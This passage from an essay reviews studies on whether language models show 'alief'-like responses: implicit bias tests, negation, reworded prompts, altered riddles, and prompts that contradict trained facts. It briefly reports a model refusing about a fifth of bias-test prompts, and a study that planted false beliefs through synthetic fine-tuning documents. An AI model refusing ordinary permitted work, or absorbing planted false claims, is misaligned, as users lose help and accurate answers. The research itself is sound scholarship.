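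Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, built a test closer to the original IAT. They used the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning as a counterpart to reaction time. Each prompt lists the words for two groups and two categories, then gives a rule. One rule matches the stereotype by pairing men with careers and women with family, and the other reverses the pairing. The model then has to apply the rule to a single name, such as "Steve".

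OpenAI's o3-mini used about 53 per cent more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of ten tests, with moderate to large effect sizes of 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern in eight tests, with smaller effects of 0.12 to 0.72. Two smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, also showed it in most tests.

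Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite of the other models on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It also refused to answer about a fifth of all prompts. But on less sensitive subjects, such as flowers and insects, it behaved like the others. Lee and Lai think safety training probably explains the reversal, although Claude's remarks about bias in its reasoning did not consistently match the token counts.

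A model that follows the rule but needs more tokens to do so resembles the person who crosses the glass bridge but hesitates. This is probably the published result on models closest to Gendler's description. Its obvious weakness is that the extra tokens are themselves deliberation. People taking the IAT have to answer as fast as they can, while the models had no limit on how long they could reason. A rule that puts flowers with unpleasant words is also strange, and the extra tokens may only come from the model checking that it has understood. Lee and Lai could not test this in o3-mini because they could not read its reasoning, and an initial analysis of what the other models wrote did not readily explain the difference.

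*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives some support to comparing reasoning token counts with reaction time. It compared people with six models on the same dilemmas about which posts a website should remove. People took longer on the dilemmas where the models used more reasoning tokens, and 10 per cent more tokens corresponded to roughly 1 to 3 per cent more time. Token counts therefore seem to track difficulty, at least on this task, but a conflict with an automatic association is only one of many reasons a task can be difficult.

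Psychologists often attribute fast and slow thought to two systems, one that works by association and one that follows rules. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, looked for a similar division in what models know about words. They built three networks for people and three for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One network linked each word to words it brings to mind, such as "doctor" to "hospital". Another linked it to the words in its definition, and the third to related categories, such as "physician". In people, the three networks had distinct structures, and gender bias was lower in the two built from definitions and categories. The models' networks were not distinct in this way, and their bias followed no consistent pattern.

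The comparison with people is unfair, which weakens this as evidence against a separate associative system in models. The human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database. Each model produced all of its own material. Part of the contrast in people may therefore reflect the difference between volunteers and a reference work. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

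### Answers before and after reasoning

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether reasoning removes the biased answers. They ran the word association test from Bai and colleagues on fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning, and repeated each test 50 times. The average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
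|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most informative because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. For Llama, they could only add an instruction to think step by step.

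The effect of reasoning also depended on the stereotype. It was largest for the link between race and guilt, second largest for the link between gender and careers, and almost absent for associations with skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that words like "dark" and "thin" have many innocent uses, so a model is less likely to treat them as a sign of prejudice.

Their second experiment used words with no connection to social groups. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually appears next to bad things, such as damage or illness, while "restore" usually appears next to good ones. The models rated the two kinds of words similarly when asked directly. In the association test, they tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency at all.

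The second experiment may be no better evidence of alief than the first, even though the models rate the words as neutral and the association survives reflection. With only four words of each kind, the ratings could have differed without the researchers detecting it. And if somebody has to put either "cause" or "restore" next to "awful", "cause" is the better answer, so thinking for longer should not change it.

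In some models, then, reasoning suppresses the associations that training has taught them to avoid, rather than associations in general. Apsel and Jones describe two ways this could happen. The model's values may shape its reasoning from the start, so that it never leans towards the stereotype, or it may begin with the stereotyped answer and then correct it. Only the second would resemble a person who feels an alief and overrules it. Researchers could tell them apart by reading the reasoning, or by stopping it at different points and measuring the probability of the stereotyped answer at each.

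### Simpler explanations

The word association test may simply invite stereotypes, because it asks for a match between two names and a list of words, and a stereotype is often the only basis for one. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* by giving the test to people. Straattaal developed in Dutch cities and mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento. The researchers asked models to match Straattaal words and ordinary Dutch words with two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. All the models ran with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.87, so the effect that Bai and colleagues found was still present in much newer models.

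Forty Dutch speakers who took a shorter version of the same test scored 0.84. In 100 of their 160 attempts, they put every Straattaal word with one name and every ordinary word with the other. They had apparently recognized the two kinds of words and sorted them on purpose. If people get a high score by sorting deliberately, a high score from a model is weak evidence that its responses are automatic.

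The models' results on the word test also didn't conflict with their stated positions. When asked directly, on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.1 and Claude both linked Straattaal with migrants about 50 points more strongly than ordinary Dutch. For people, the difference was 45 points. Models that scored higher on the word test tended to give more stereotyped ratings, with a correlation of 0.58. For people, the correlation between the ratings and a real IAT was only 0.19. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both tests may reflect the same learned associations in a model. That seems plausible, although the first correlation is across models and instructions, while the second is across individual people.

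The task's invitation to make associations can explain most of the word association results, including those in which chatbots favour themselves. It can also explain why side-by-side comparisons increase bias, since they push a model to find a difference. It explains Hofmann's results less well, where the model saw one text at a time and no group was named. The model was asked what sort of person would write like that, but this does not explain why its answers were so negative. Nor does the invitation explain the extra tokens that Lee and Lai found, because their prompts specified exactly which pairing to use.

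Another explanation is that models do better with text that resembles what they saw often in training. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues later found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better overall, but was still more accurate on probable material and used fewer reasoning tokens on it. This effect could explain much of what Lee and Lai found, since "men with family, women with career" is the less common pairing in ordinary text, but it cannot explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reversed results on race and gender.

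Training frequency explains where associations come from, including those with koalas and the word "cause" as well as those with race. Banaji criticizes people who dismiss a model's bias because "it's in its training data", and points out that human biases come from experience too. She is right that explaining where a habit came from doesn't show it isn't a habit. Gendler also traces aliefs to past experience, so explaining an association by training frequency does not rule out its being an alief.

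But frequency alone does not predict a gap. The web contains plenty of open racism, and a model that only copied common patterns would repeat it when asked. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but do nothing about the hidden kind. This fits their finding that GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, openly linked African Americans with much more positive adjectives than GPT-3 did, but linked the dialect with adjectives that were no less negative. Common patterns and selective training together would produce most of the gaps in this section, without a separate kind of mental state. They do not explain why reasoning helped Claude and the OpenAI model but left Gemini and Llama almost unchanged, unless the companies' training differed in ways that outsiders cannot see.

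The evidence counts against the last simple explanation, which is that the models lack some ability. If they misjudged African American English because they understood it badly, better understanding should reduce the prejudice. But Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect and showed greater hidden prejudice. Oldenhof and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the Straattaal words that each model could correctly paraphrase, and the bias fell only slightly.

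The ability to recognise that a task involves a stereotype may matter more. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own biased answers, it mostly failed to detect anything wrong. Reasoning may help by giving a model the chance to detect the stereotype, which would explain why it works best on the best-known ones.

If so, these cases differ from Gendler's, because the people who hesitated over the sugar water knew at the time that it was harmless. A model that has not registered that a word list concerns race is more like someone who has not yet thought about the label on the bottle. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) partly separates the two kinds of case by measuring a model's associations and then asking the same model to reflect on them. A test of alief should reverse that order, so that the model first states that the two groups do not differ and then chooses between their members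 with that statement still in its context.

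## Do the responses resist negation, rewording and evidence as aliefs do?

A fair test of alief gives a model a correction, checks that the model has taken it in, and then looks for the old response. The stereotype studies mostly skip the second step. Researchers working on other problems have come closer to such a test, usually without being interested in alief. They have added "not" to questions, rephrased them, contradicted what a model learned in training, and raised the stakes. These changes roughly match Gendler's four tests.

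The results are easy to misinterpret because a model that repeats its old answer may have processed the correction wrongly. The people who hesitated over Rozin's "not poison" label understood it, so a model resembles them only if it processed the correction accurately.

### Negation

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" to fill-in-the-blank questions about facts and tested several early models, including BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot". Across eight sets of questions, the larger version of BERT gave the same top answer with and without "not" for 0.3 to 54 per cent of the questions, depending on the set. The share reached 89 per cent for one version of ELMo, an older model.

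A single misleading word had a similar effect. Given "Talk? Birds can", BERT answered "talk". On most of the question sets, adding a well-chosen wrong word lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly without the word. This looks like the effect of the word "cyanide", since a word influences the response in a way that the meaning of the sentence doesn't justify.

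But BERT probably misread the negation. Kassner and Schütze trained a smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised about 90 per cent of the training sentences but got only about 20 per cent of new ones right. After further training on labelling sentences as true or false, it scored 100 per cent. A model that has never learned what "not" does differs from a person who hesitates despite understanding the label.

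According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a 2023 study of GPT-3 and related models found that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, until developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

Current models still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built about 105,000 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the eight models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one 37 to 71 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 52 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 per cent. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

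Yoon and colleagues also examined what happens inside four of the open models. When a model succeeded, "not" weakened the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened others that favour another city. When it failed, the same changes occurred but were smaller. One component of Google's Gemma 3 12B normally gives more than a third of its attention to words like "Spain", which identify the answer. Negation cut that share to 9 per cent when the model succeeded and 17 per cent when it failed. Doubling the effect of "not" on a few hundred selected neurons made the model drop the original answer in about 41 per cent of the cases it had got wrong.

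So these models do register the word "not", but its effect is too weak to overcome the familiar answer, much as the intention to walk might be too weak to overcome fear on the Skywalk. This is the best internal evidence so far of a conflict like the ones Gendler describes. It still falls short of her cases, because a model could carry a trace of "not" without being able to report what the question means. The questions are also strange, since almost anything is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably treat the word as a typing mistake. Asking the model afterwards whether Madrid satisfies the question would help to separate these possibilities.

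On moral questions, negation can affect the stated position itself. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal. In half of the simplest prompts, the proposal was that somebody should do something, such as override a patient's refusal of treatment, and in the other half it was that they should not. Four small open models agreed with "should" 24 per cent of the time and with "should not" about 23 per cent of the time. They mostly disagreed with both, as if "not" made no difference. Disagreeing with both would be consistent if they considered the action optional, but human coders found that view in only one of 198 responses.

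The yes-or-no format exaggerates the problem because it forces refusals and hedges into a yes or a no. Commercial models were mostly steadier, and the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 was 57 per cent less sensitive to the framing than the version without reasoning. In 13 per cent of the hand-coded responses, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict. This could reflect a gap between belief and reaction, but the models could also have misread the double negative in disagreeing with a "should not", as people sometimes do.

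A correction might work better during training, while the association is still forming. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that presented false claims as facts. Some of the documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the most outrageous claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Only a version that presented the claims themselves as false stopped the model from believing them.

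A mind that weighed the notice properly would have discounted the documents, so this learning looks arational in Gendler's sense. But the documents produced a quasi-belief rather than a belief-discordant alief, which would require the model to deny the claim when asked but write elsewhere as though it were true.

### Rewording

If alief is hyperopaque, as Gendler proposes, a response should change when equivalent words replace the trigger. Models' responses readily change in this way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy differed greatly between negation written as a prefix, such as "un-", and the same negation written as "not".

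Other experiments change how a user expresses a belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models statements like "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asked whether the user believed it. The correct answer is yes whether or not the belief is true, but GPT-4o said it could not tell. Fifteen models averaged 92 per cent accuracy when the user's belief was true and 54 per cent when it was false. When the false belief was somebody else's, they averaged 81 per cent.

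Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the test on ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The gap between accuracy on true and on false claims depended heavily on the phrase:

| Phrase | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember" | +50 |
| "I am certain" | +49 |
| "I believe" | +28 |
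| "I seriously doubt" | −14 |

Being certain is very different from vaguely remembering, but the right answer is the same for all of these phrases, because in each case the user has just stated the attitude the question asks about.

The models seem to have judged whether the claim was true instead of answering the question they were asked. They checked the claim in many of their written explanations, and on false claims those explanations led to the right answer only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the other explanations. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over four ordinary phrases such as "I think", while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking.

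One sentence of instruction removed most of the error, which counts against calling it an alief, since learning that the glass is safe does little to reduce the visitor's fear. The error also fits alief poorly because the model's knowledge about knuckles and arthritis makes it harder to answer a simple question about the user, which is closer to a belief interfering with a task than to a habit interfering with a belief.

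Wording affects models' stated positions as well as their automatic responses. It changes nearly everything they do, including their moral verdicts, their logic and their answers to direct questions. Gendler's contrast relies on beliefs staying the same across wordings that the subject knows to be equivalent, but models' stated positions are not reliably that stable. Sensitivity to wording therefore cannot distinguish a model's aliefs from its beliefs.

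A narrower version of the test could still work. The experimenter would first ask the model whether two phrases are equivalent, then use both in a direct question and in a task that invites an automatic response. If the automatic response is an alief, it should shift more than the direct answer, and toward the words' associations. If the model is just fragile in general, both should shift by similar amounts, in no particular direction. None of these experiments includes that comparison.

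### Familiar questions with new answers

The reverse experiment keeps the form of a question and changes its meaning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and altered each one slightly to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days later, so there is no trick to explain.

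Nine models running without extended reasoning solved 85 per cent of the real riddles and 51 per cent of the altered ones, while a hundred people solved 51 per cent of the real riddles and 81 per cent of the altered ones. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always answered as if it still contained a trick.

Memorisation seems to be responsible. To test for it, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of every real riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This closely resembles the wallet case, in that a familiar cue starts a well-practised routine, which continues even though the facts have changed. Some models were less prone to this than others, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detected that the altered riddles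 needed only a literal answer.

Gendler, however, was consciously thinking that her wallet was in New Haven. The riddle experiment did not test whether the models had registered the word "Monday". They may have processed the altered riddle as the original, as people often overlook a misprint in a familiar phrase.

To address this problem, Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, 2025) altered competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles, then used another model to judge whether the early part of each written solution reflected the altered condition. Their main score is the share of correct answers among the attempts that passed this check. On the puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B passed in 96 per cent of its attempts with reasoning switched on, but only 38 per cent of those reached the right answer. With reasoning off, its score was 74 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score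 fell from 80 to 66 per cent when it reasoned, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed.

These attempts have the same structure as Rozin's experiment, since the model registers the correction but still gives the old response. They also complicate Apsel and Jones's earlier finding that reasoning reduces some stereotyped answers. Here reasoning usually made matters worse, apparently because the model reverted to the familiar solution as the text grew longer.

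The models' written reasoning is less like alief. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, and the model reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile, which restored the famous problem about multiplying rabbits. A model that was told a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, another well-known problem, took the statement for a typing error. Rozin's participants gave no such excuses and admitted that their reluctance had no basis. Someone who refused the drink because she thought the word "not" was a misprint would be acting on a belief, however unreasonable.

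Jang and colleagues tried to rule out distrust of the question as the explanation by adding hints, including one that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow it as written. On altered problems from one competition, Qwen3-32B improved from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent, depending on the hint, compared with 75 per cent on the original problems. Distrust therefore explains only part of the failure. The errors that remained after the hints are better candidates for alief, although some may have occurred only because the mathematics was hard.

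### Evidence

A model's training and its prompt can also conflict on a plain fact. Earlier studies of such conflicts seemed to contradict each other. In a 2021 study, models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time, while in a 2024 study they followed the prompt about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, thinks the documents partly explain the difference. The older study swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while the newer one used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

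Jeripity Venkata then asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by a sentence that gave a wrong answer. In a second version, the model answered before it saw the contradicting sentence. A third version, used on 100 of the questions, added a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer from the prompt.

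| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The models usually adopt the prompt's wrong answer even after giving their own, although all five did so less often in that case. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly resisted the wrong answer, but Llama still adopted it about half the time and DeepSeek more often. Models give way less often on well-known facts. After giving its own answer, Claude switched on 95 per cent of the obscure questions but 72 per cent of the famous ones. These figures overstate how easily models abandon what they know, because the models could answer only 40 to 62 per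 cent of the questions correctly to begin with.

Luo, Rath and colleagues avoided that weakness in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026). They used 86 questions in health, economics and psychology that each of five recent models could answer correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Another model wrote a realistic document supporting a wrong answer. The models still chose the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others.

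Stored facts therefore behave quite unlike aliefs in these tests. Gendler holds that an alief usually needs new experience to change it, while a single sentence was enough to overturn many of these answers. Whether changing an answer this easily counts as responding to reasons is a separate question. In the riddles, by contrast, the models stuck to a familiar answer even though the prompt made it wrong. Perhaps prompts override facts a model retrieves on request more easily than sequences it has memorised. This is a guess, because the experiments used different models and materials.

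These experiments also measure only the model's direct answer, but the most important test for alief is what the model does afterwards. Suppose a document persuades a model that somebody else directed a famous film. An alief would show up later if the old director's name appeared in a summary of the film's reception, or if it stayed unusually probable at the point where the new name appears. Adding such a task to the existing experiments would take little extra work.

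Luo and colleagues did separate responses that mentioned the conflict from those that did not. Only about a third mentioned it, and in those the model was much more likely to keep its original answer. In the most common failure, the model adopted the document's false answer without mentioning the conflict. But sometimes a model, most often Gemini or Qwen, mentioned the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user.

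When a prompt supplies a document and then a question, a model that points out an error in the document and then follows it may be guessing that the user wants to know what the document implies, so its answer need not go against its stated position. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, telling the models which source to trust changed their behaviour more than anything else did. Mistakes that persist after such an instruction are stronger candidates for alief. After a warning only that the document might contain errors, DeepSeek still adopted the wrong answer for 39 per cent of the most famous questions, and Llama for 27 per cent. Even so, somebody unsure of the answer could reasonably keep trusting the document after that warning.

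### Stakes

Luo and colleagues also varied the stakes. They placed the false documents inside requests for writing help. The low-stakes requests were for text such as a personal blog or private notes, and the high-stakes requests were for text that readers would trust and act on, such as an official leaflet.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to do the task when the stakes were high, while the other three models showed little or no difference. All five pointed out the conflict about equally often in both versions. Plausibility mattered far more than the stakes did. The models pointed out nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

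Unlike Gendler's aliefs, Price's half-beliefs disappear when something important depends on them. Raising the stakes made little difference, which seems to fit alief better than half-belief. But an ordinary mistaken belief would also survive high stakes. In most of the responses to plausible documents, the model had probably accepted the false claim silently, so it had no conflict for the stakes to resolve.

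The study also scored only what the models wrote, not the probabilities behind it. A closer test would raise the stakes only in cases where a model has already identified the false claim.

Warnings worked much better than stakes, at least for the three commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. But that warning gave the models a reason for doubt and also told them to ignore the document, while the leaflet only gave a reason for care. The models may have been following an instruction without becoming more careful. Giving them the reason for doubt without the instruction would show whether the reason alone makes them more careful.

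## If a model only associates, what is left for alief to contrast with?

Asking whether a reason makes a model more careful assumes that a model can respond to reasons. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that it probably can't. They claim that if language models think, they think only by association. This would be awkward for alief, because Gendler explains alief largely by how it differs from belief, and a mind with only associations would have no beliefs.

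### An argument that models do not think

Gottlieb and colleagues begin with an argument for a more sceptical conclusion. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are rational by nature, and that ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT does not think.

A thinker is "rational" in this sense if most of her inferences are correct, meaning that her starting beliefs support her conclusions. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang expect a model to fail this test because its starting beliefs would all be about patterns of words. A model that drew a conclusion about Paris from how people use the word "Paris" would be confusing the city with its name.

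Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a step as wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. So a model that reasoned badly would be irrational but would still be thinking.

Something can also fail to be rational by being arational, meaning that standards of good and bad reasoning do not apply to it. Rocks are arational because they don't think. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that a thinker could be arational too, if each of its thoughts simply called up the next. They do not discuss alief, but on their view a model's whole mind, if it has one, would be arational, as Gendler says alief is.

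### How to recognise an association

An associative transition moves from one representation to another only because of a stored link, as when the thought of Paris brings up the thought of France. An inferential transition moves from premises to a conclusion and responds to reasons or follows a rule, as when someone who believes that it rained last night concludes that the ground is wet. The two can look the same from outside, so Gottlieb and colleagues ask what it takes to change them.

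They use an example from Eric Mandelbaum, the philosopher who wrote *Against Alief*. A woman eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards the smell of it makes her feel sick. She then learns that somebody had poisoned the fish, so lutefisk itself was not to blame, but the smell still makes her feel sick. According to Mandelbaum, only two procedures can change an association like this:

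- Extinction presents one half of the pair repeatedly without the other. A dog that salivates when it hears a bell will stop doing so if the bell rings often enough without any food.
- Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the response. A dog that likes to leave the yard will stop trying if its collar gives it a shock each time.

Gottlieb and colleagues adopt the criterion that a transition is associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not rational intervention, can change it directly. The word "directly" excludes brain damage, which would disrupt both inferences and associations. They argue that only extinction and counterconditioning directly change a model's transitions, so those transitions are probably associative.

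To support this, Gottlieb and colleagues go through the ways people change what a model does. One is continued pretraining. Suppose a model has been trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so it writes "furiously" after "sleep". Its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" hardly ever follows "sleep", and the weights shift until the model writes "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues consider this a clear case of extinction, since the model keeps seeing "sleep" without "furiously".

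Gottlieb and colleagues see fine-tuning as counterconditioning. A model that has learned from internet forums might tell users "that's a stupid question". Human raters give this reply low scores, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to produce higher-scoring replies, and the model stops writing it. The low score serves the same function as a shock in conditioning, though Gottlieb and colleagues do not assume that the model feels anything.

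Users can also change the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less probable token. A higher temperature might turn "In France" into "France, which is in Europe". Gottlieb and colleagues compare changing these settings to implanting electrodes that make a person think of food whenever she tries to solve an equation. The electrodes would interfere with her thinking without revealing what kind of thinking it had been, so they don't count changing the settings as a direct change.

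The "sleep furiously" model suits the argument well because a model that has seen one sentence can learn only which word follows which. Training on real documents is less clearly a case of extinction. In *Believe It or Not*, presenting the invented claims as false kept the model from believing them, though a weaker warning often did not. If training only strengthened links between words that occur together, a denial should have much the same effect as an assertion.

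The treatment of fine-tuning has a different problem. A child may learn long division through praise for right answers and still divide by following a rule, so how she learned it does not tell us how she does it. In a model, nearly every lasting change comes from the same sort of training. Even a model that followed the rules of logic perfectly would need more training to permanently stop following them, so Gottlieb and colleagues' description of training would fit that model just as well. Their case therefore depends on the remaining way to change what a model does, which is talking to it.

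### Can a prompt supply a belief?

If a model calls Baltimore the capital of Texas, a user can type "Baltimore is not in Texas" and the model may correct itself. The user seems to have given it a reason. In-context learning, in which a model learns a new pattern from the prompt alone, looks even less like association. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then asks about 4, a model can answer 9, apparently by working out that y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this "does not look terribly like associative learning".

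They nevertheless deny that chatting is rational intervention:

1. To change a transition rationally, the user has to supply a reason that the model then acts on.
2. Nobody acts on a reason without believing it.
3. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, so a new belief requires a change in the weights.
4. Chatting leaves the weights as they were.
5. So chatting cannot change a model's transitions rationally.

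They also consider a weaker standard, under which a prompt could be a rational influence just by directing the model's attention. But on the account they use, attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, so applying this standard requires already knowing whether models make inferences.

The claim that a new belief requires new weights is the weakest step. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories, but if someone tells her that the milk is off, she can believe it for a few minutes and pour the milk away. A model could have a similar state. As it processes a conversation, it computes activations, which are temporary numbers that carry information from the text so far and help determine the next token. They depend on the prompt as well as the weights, and they can affect everything the model writes until the conversation ends. In *Standards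 for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) write that models may update their beliefs temporarily in context.

This step seems to depend on whether "the model" means the underlying system or one running copy of it, though Gottlieb and colleagues say they hope nothing does. The copy having a conversation can learn a good deal from it, even though the stored weights don't change. Their definition of thoughts also includes currently active judgements as well as standing beliefs, so it is unclear why only a standing belief could supply a reason.

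The argument has another gap, even if no prompt ever gives a model a reason. Under the criterion, a transition counts as associative if *only* extinction or counterconditioning can change it directly. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that chatting seems to be neither. If chatting directly changes a model's transitions, rationally or not, then extinction and counterconditioning are not the only methods that can.

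They could reply that a prompt does not change the transition. The new sentence gives the model a different starting point, but the old link is still there, so "Baltimore" may return in the next conversation. That description is reasonable, but it also fits a person who draws a conclusion from a fact they have just learned, which is ordinary inference. And the woman who ate the lutefisk cannot get rid of her nausea by hearing a new fact, whereas a single false sentence overturned most of the models' answers in the earlier experiments on prompts that contradict trained knowledge.

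### States that come from the prompt

Researchers have looked inside models for temporary states of this kind. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used sequences of letters from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple random process that moves between a few hidden states and produces a letter with each move. An observer who sees only the letters can't know which state the process is in. The best she can do is to give each state a probability and revise the probabilities after every letter:

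new probability of state j = Σ over i [ old probability of state i × p(this letter, then state j | state i) ] ÷ p(this letter | letters so far)

Balcells and colleagues call this set of probabilities a "belief state". The term is technical and does not mean belief in the ordinary sense.

The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 of these processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. They then trained probes, which are small separate programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations (its internal numbers). The best probes recovered the correct probabilities with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 means a perfect match. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities so that they no longer matched the activations, the probes failed almost completely.

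They also changed the activations directly. Replacing the relevant part with a state from an unrelated point made the models' predictions much worse. When an intervention kept the correct state, the predictions were about as good as before. So the models were using this information to make predictions, as well as containing it.

The weights stayed fixed, and the new processes are very unlikely to have appeared in training. A prompt can therefore create a temporary state that follows the evidence closely and guides what the model does next, which is much of what step 3 was meant to rule out. But these states concern a random process that prints letters, and the models needed thousands of letters before their predictions settled. Even then, the predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only as accurate as those of a method that uses only about the last four letters.

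*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result and compares it with a simpler explanation, that the model predicts a sequence by recording which item tends to follow which. That method is about as close to pure association as possible. When the task required more, the model appeared to bypass these pair statistics and use a richer representation. The study also gives a reason to be careful with probes, because a probe could already read the belief state in the model's earliest layers, but replacing the activations there did not have the expected effect on the output.

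In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect whether a model represents an ordinary statement as true, and placed a premise before the statement. For example, the premise might concern whether December falls in New York's winter, and the statement whether New York's days are shortest in December. In four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, premises generally changed the probes' output for the statement. They also shifted a model's internal representation of the premise towards "true" or "false", and their results suggest that this affects how the model represents the statement that depends on it.

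That resembles a premise supporting a conclusion, but premises that should have made no difference often had an effect too. These were unrelated sentences and sentences in which random characters replaced the letters. Someone reasoning would ignore a line of random characters. The models were apparently doing something between inference and association, at least at that size.

Schouten and colleagues distinguish between judging a statement on the assumption that a premise is true and judging it in light of one's own view of the premise. A model that only assumes the premise may be doing something closer to what Gendler calls imagination than to belief, since people can reason well about a story they know to be false.

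### Written reasoning and checked proofs

Gottlieb and colleagues' argument about chatting would also apply to a model's written reasoning, because the weights don't change there either. But if activations can hold temporary beliefs, a written step can serve as an ordinary premise. For example, the model might write that x is even and rely on that a few lines later.

It is less clear how well models keep track of such commitments. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, to measure a model's consistency separately from its ability to find the right answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the same models made more logical errors.

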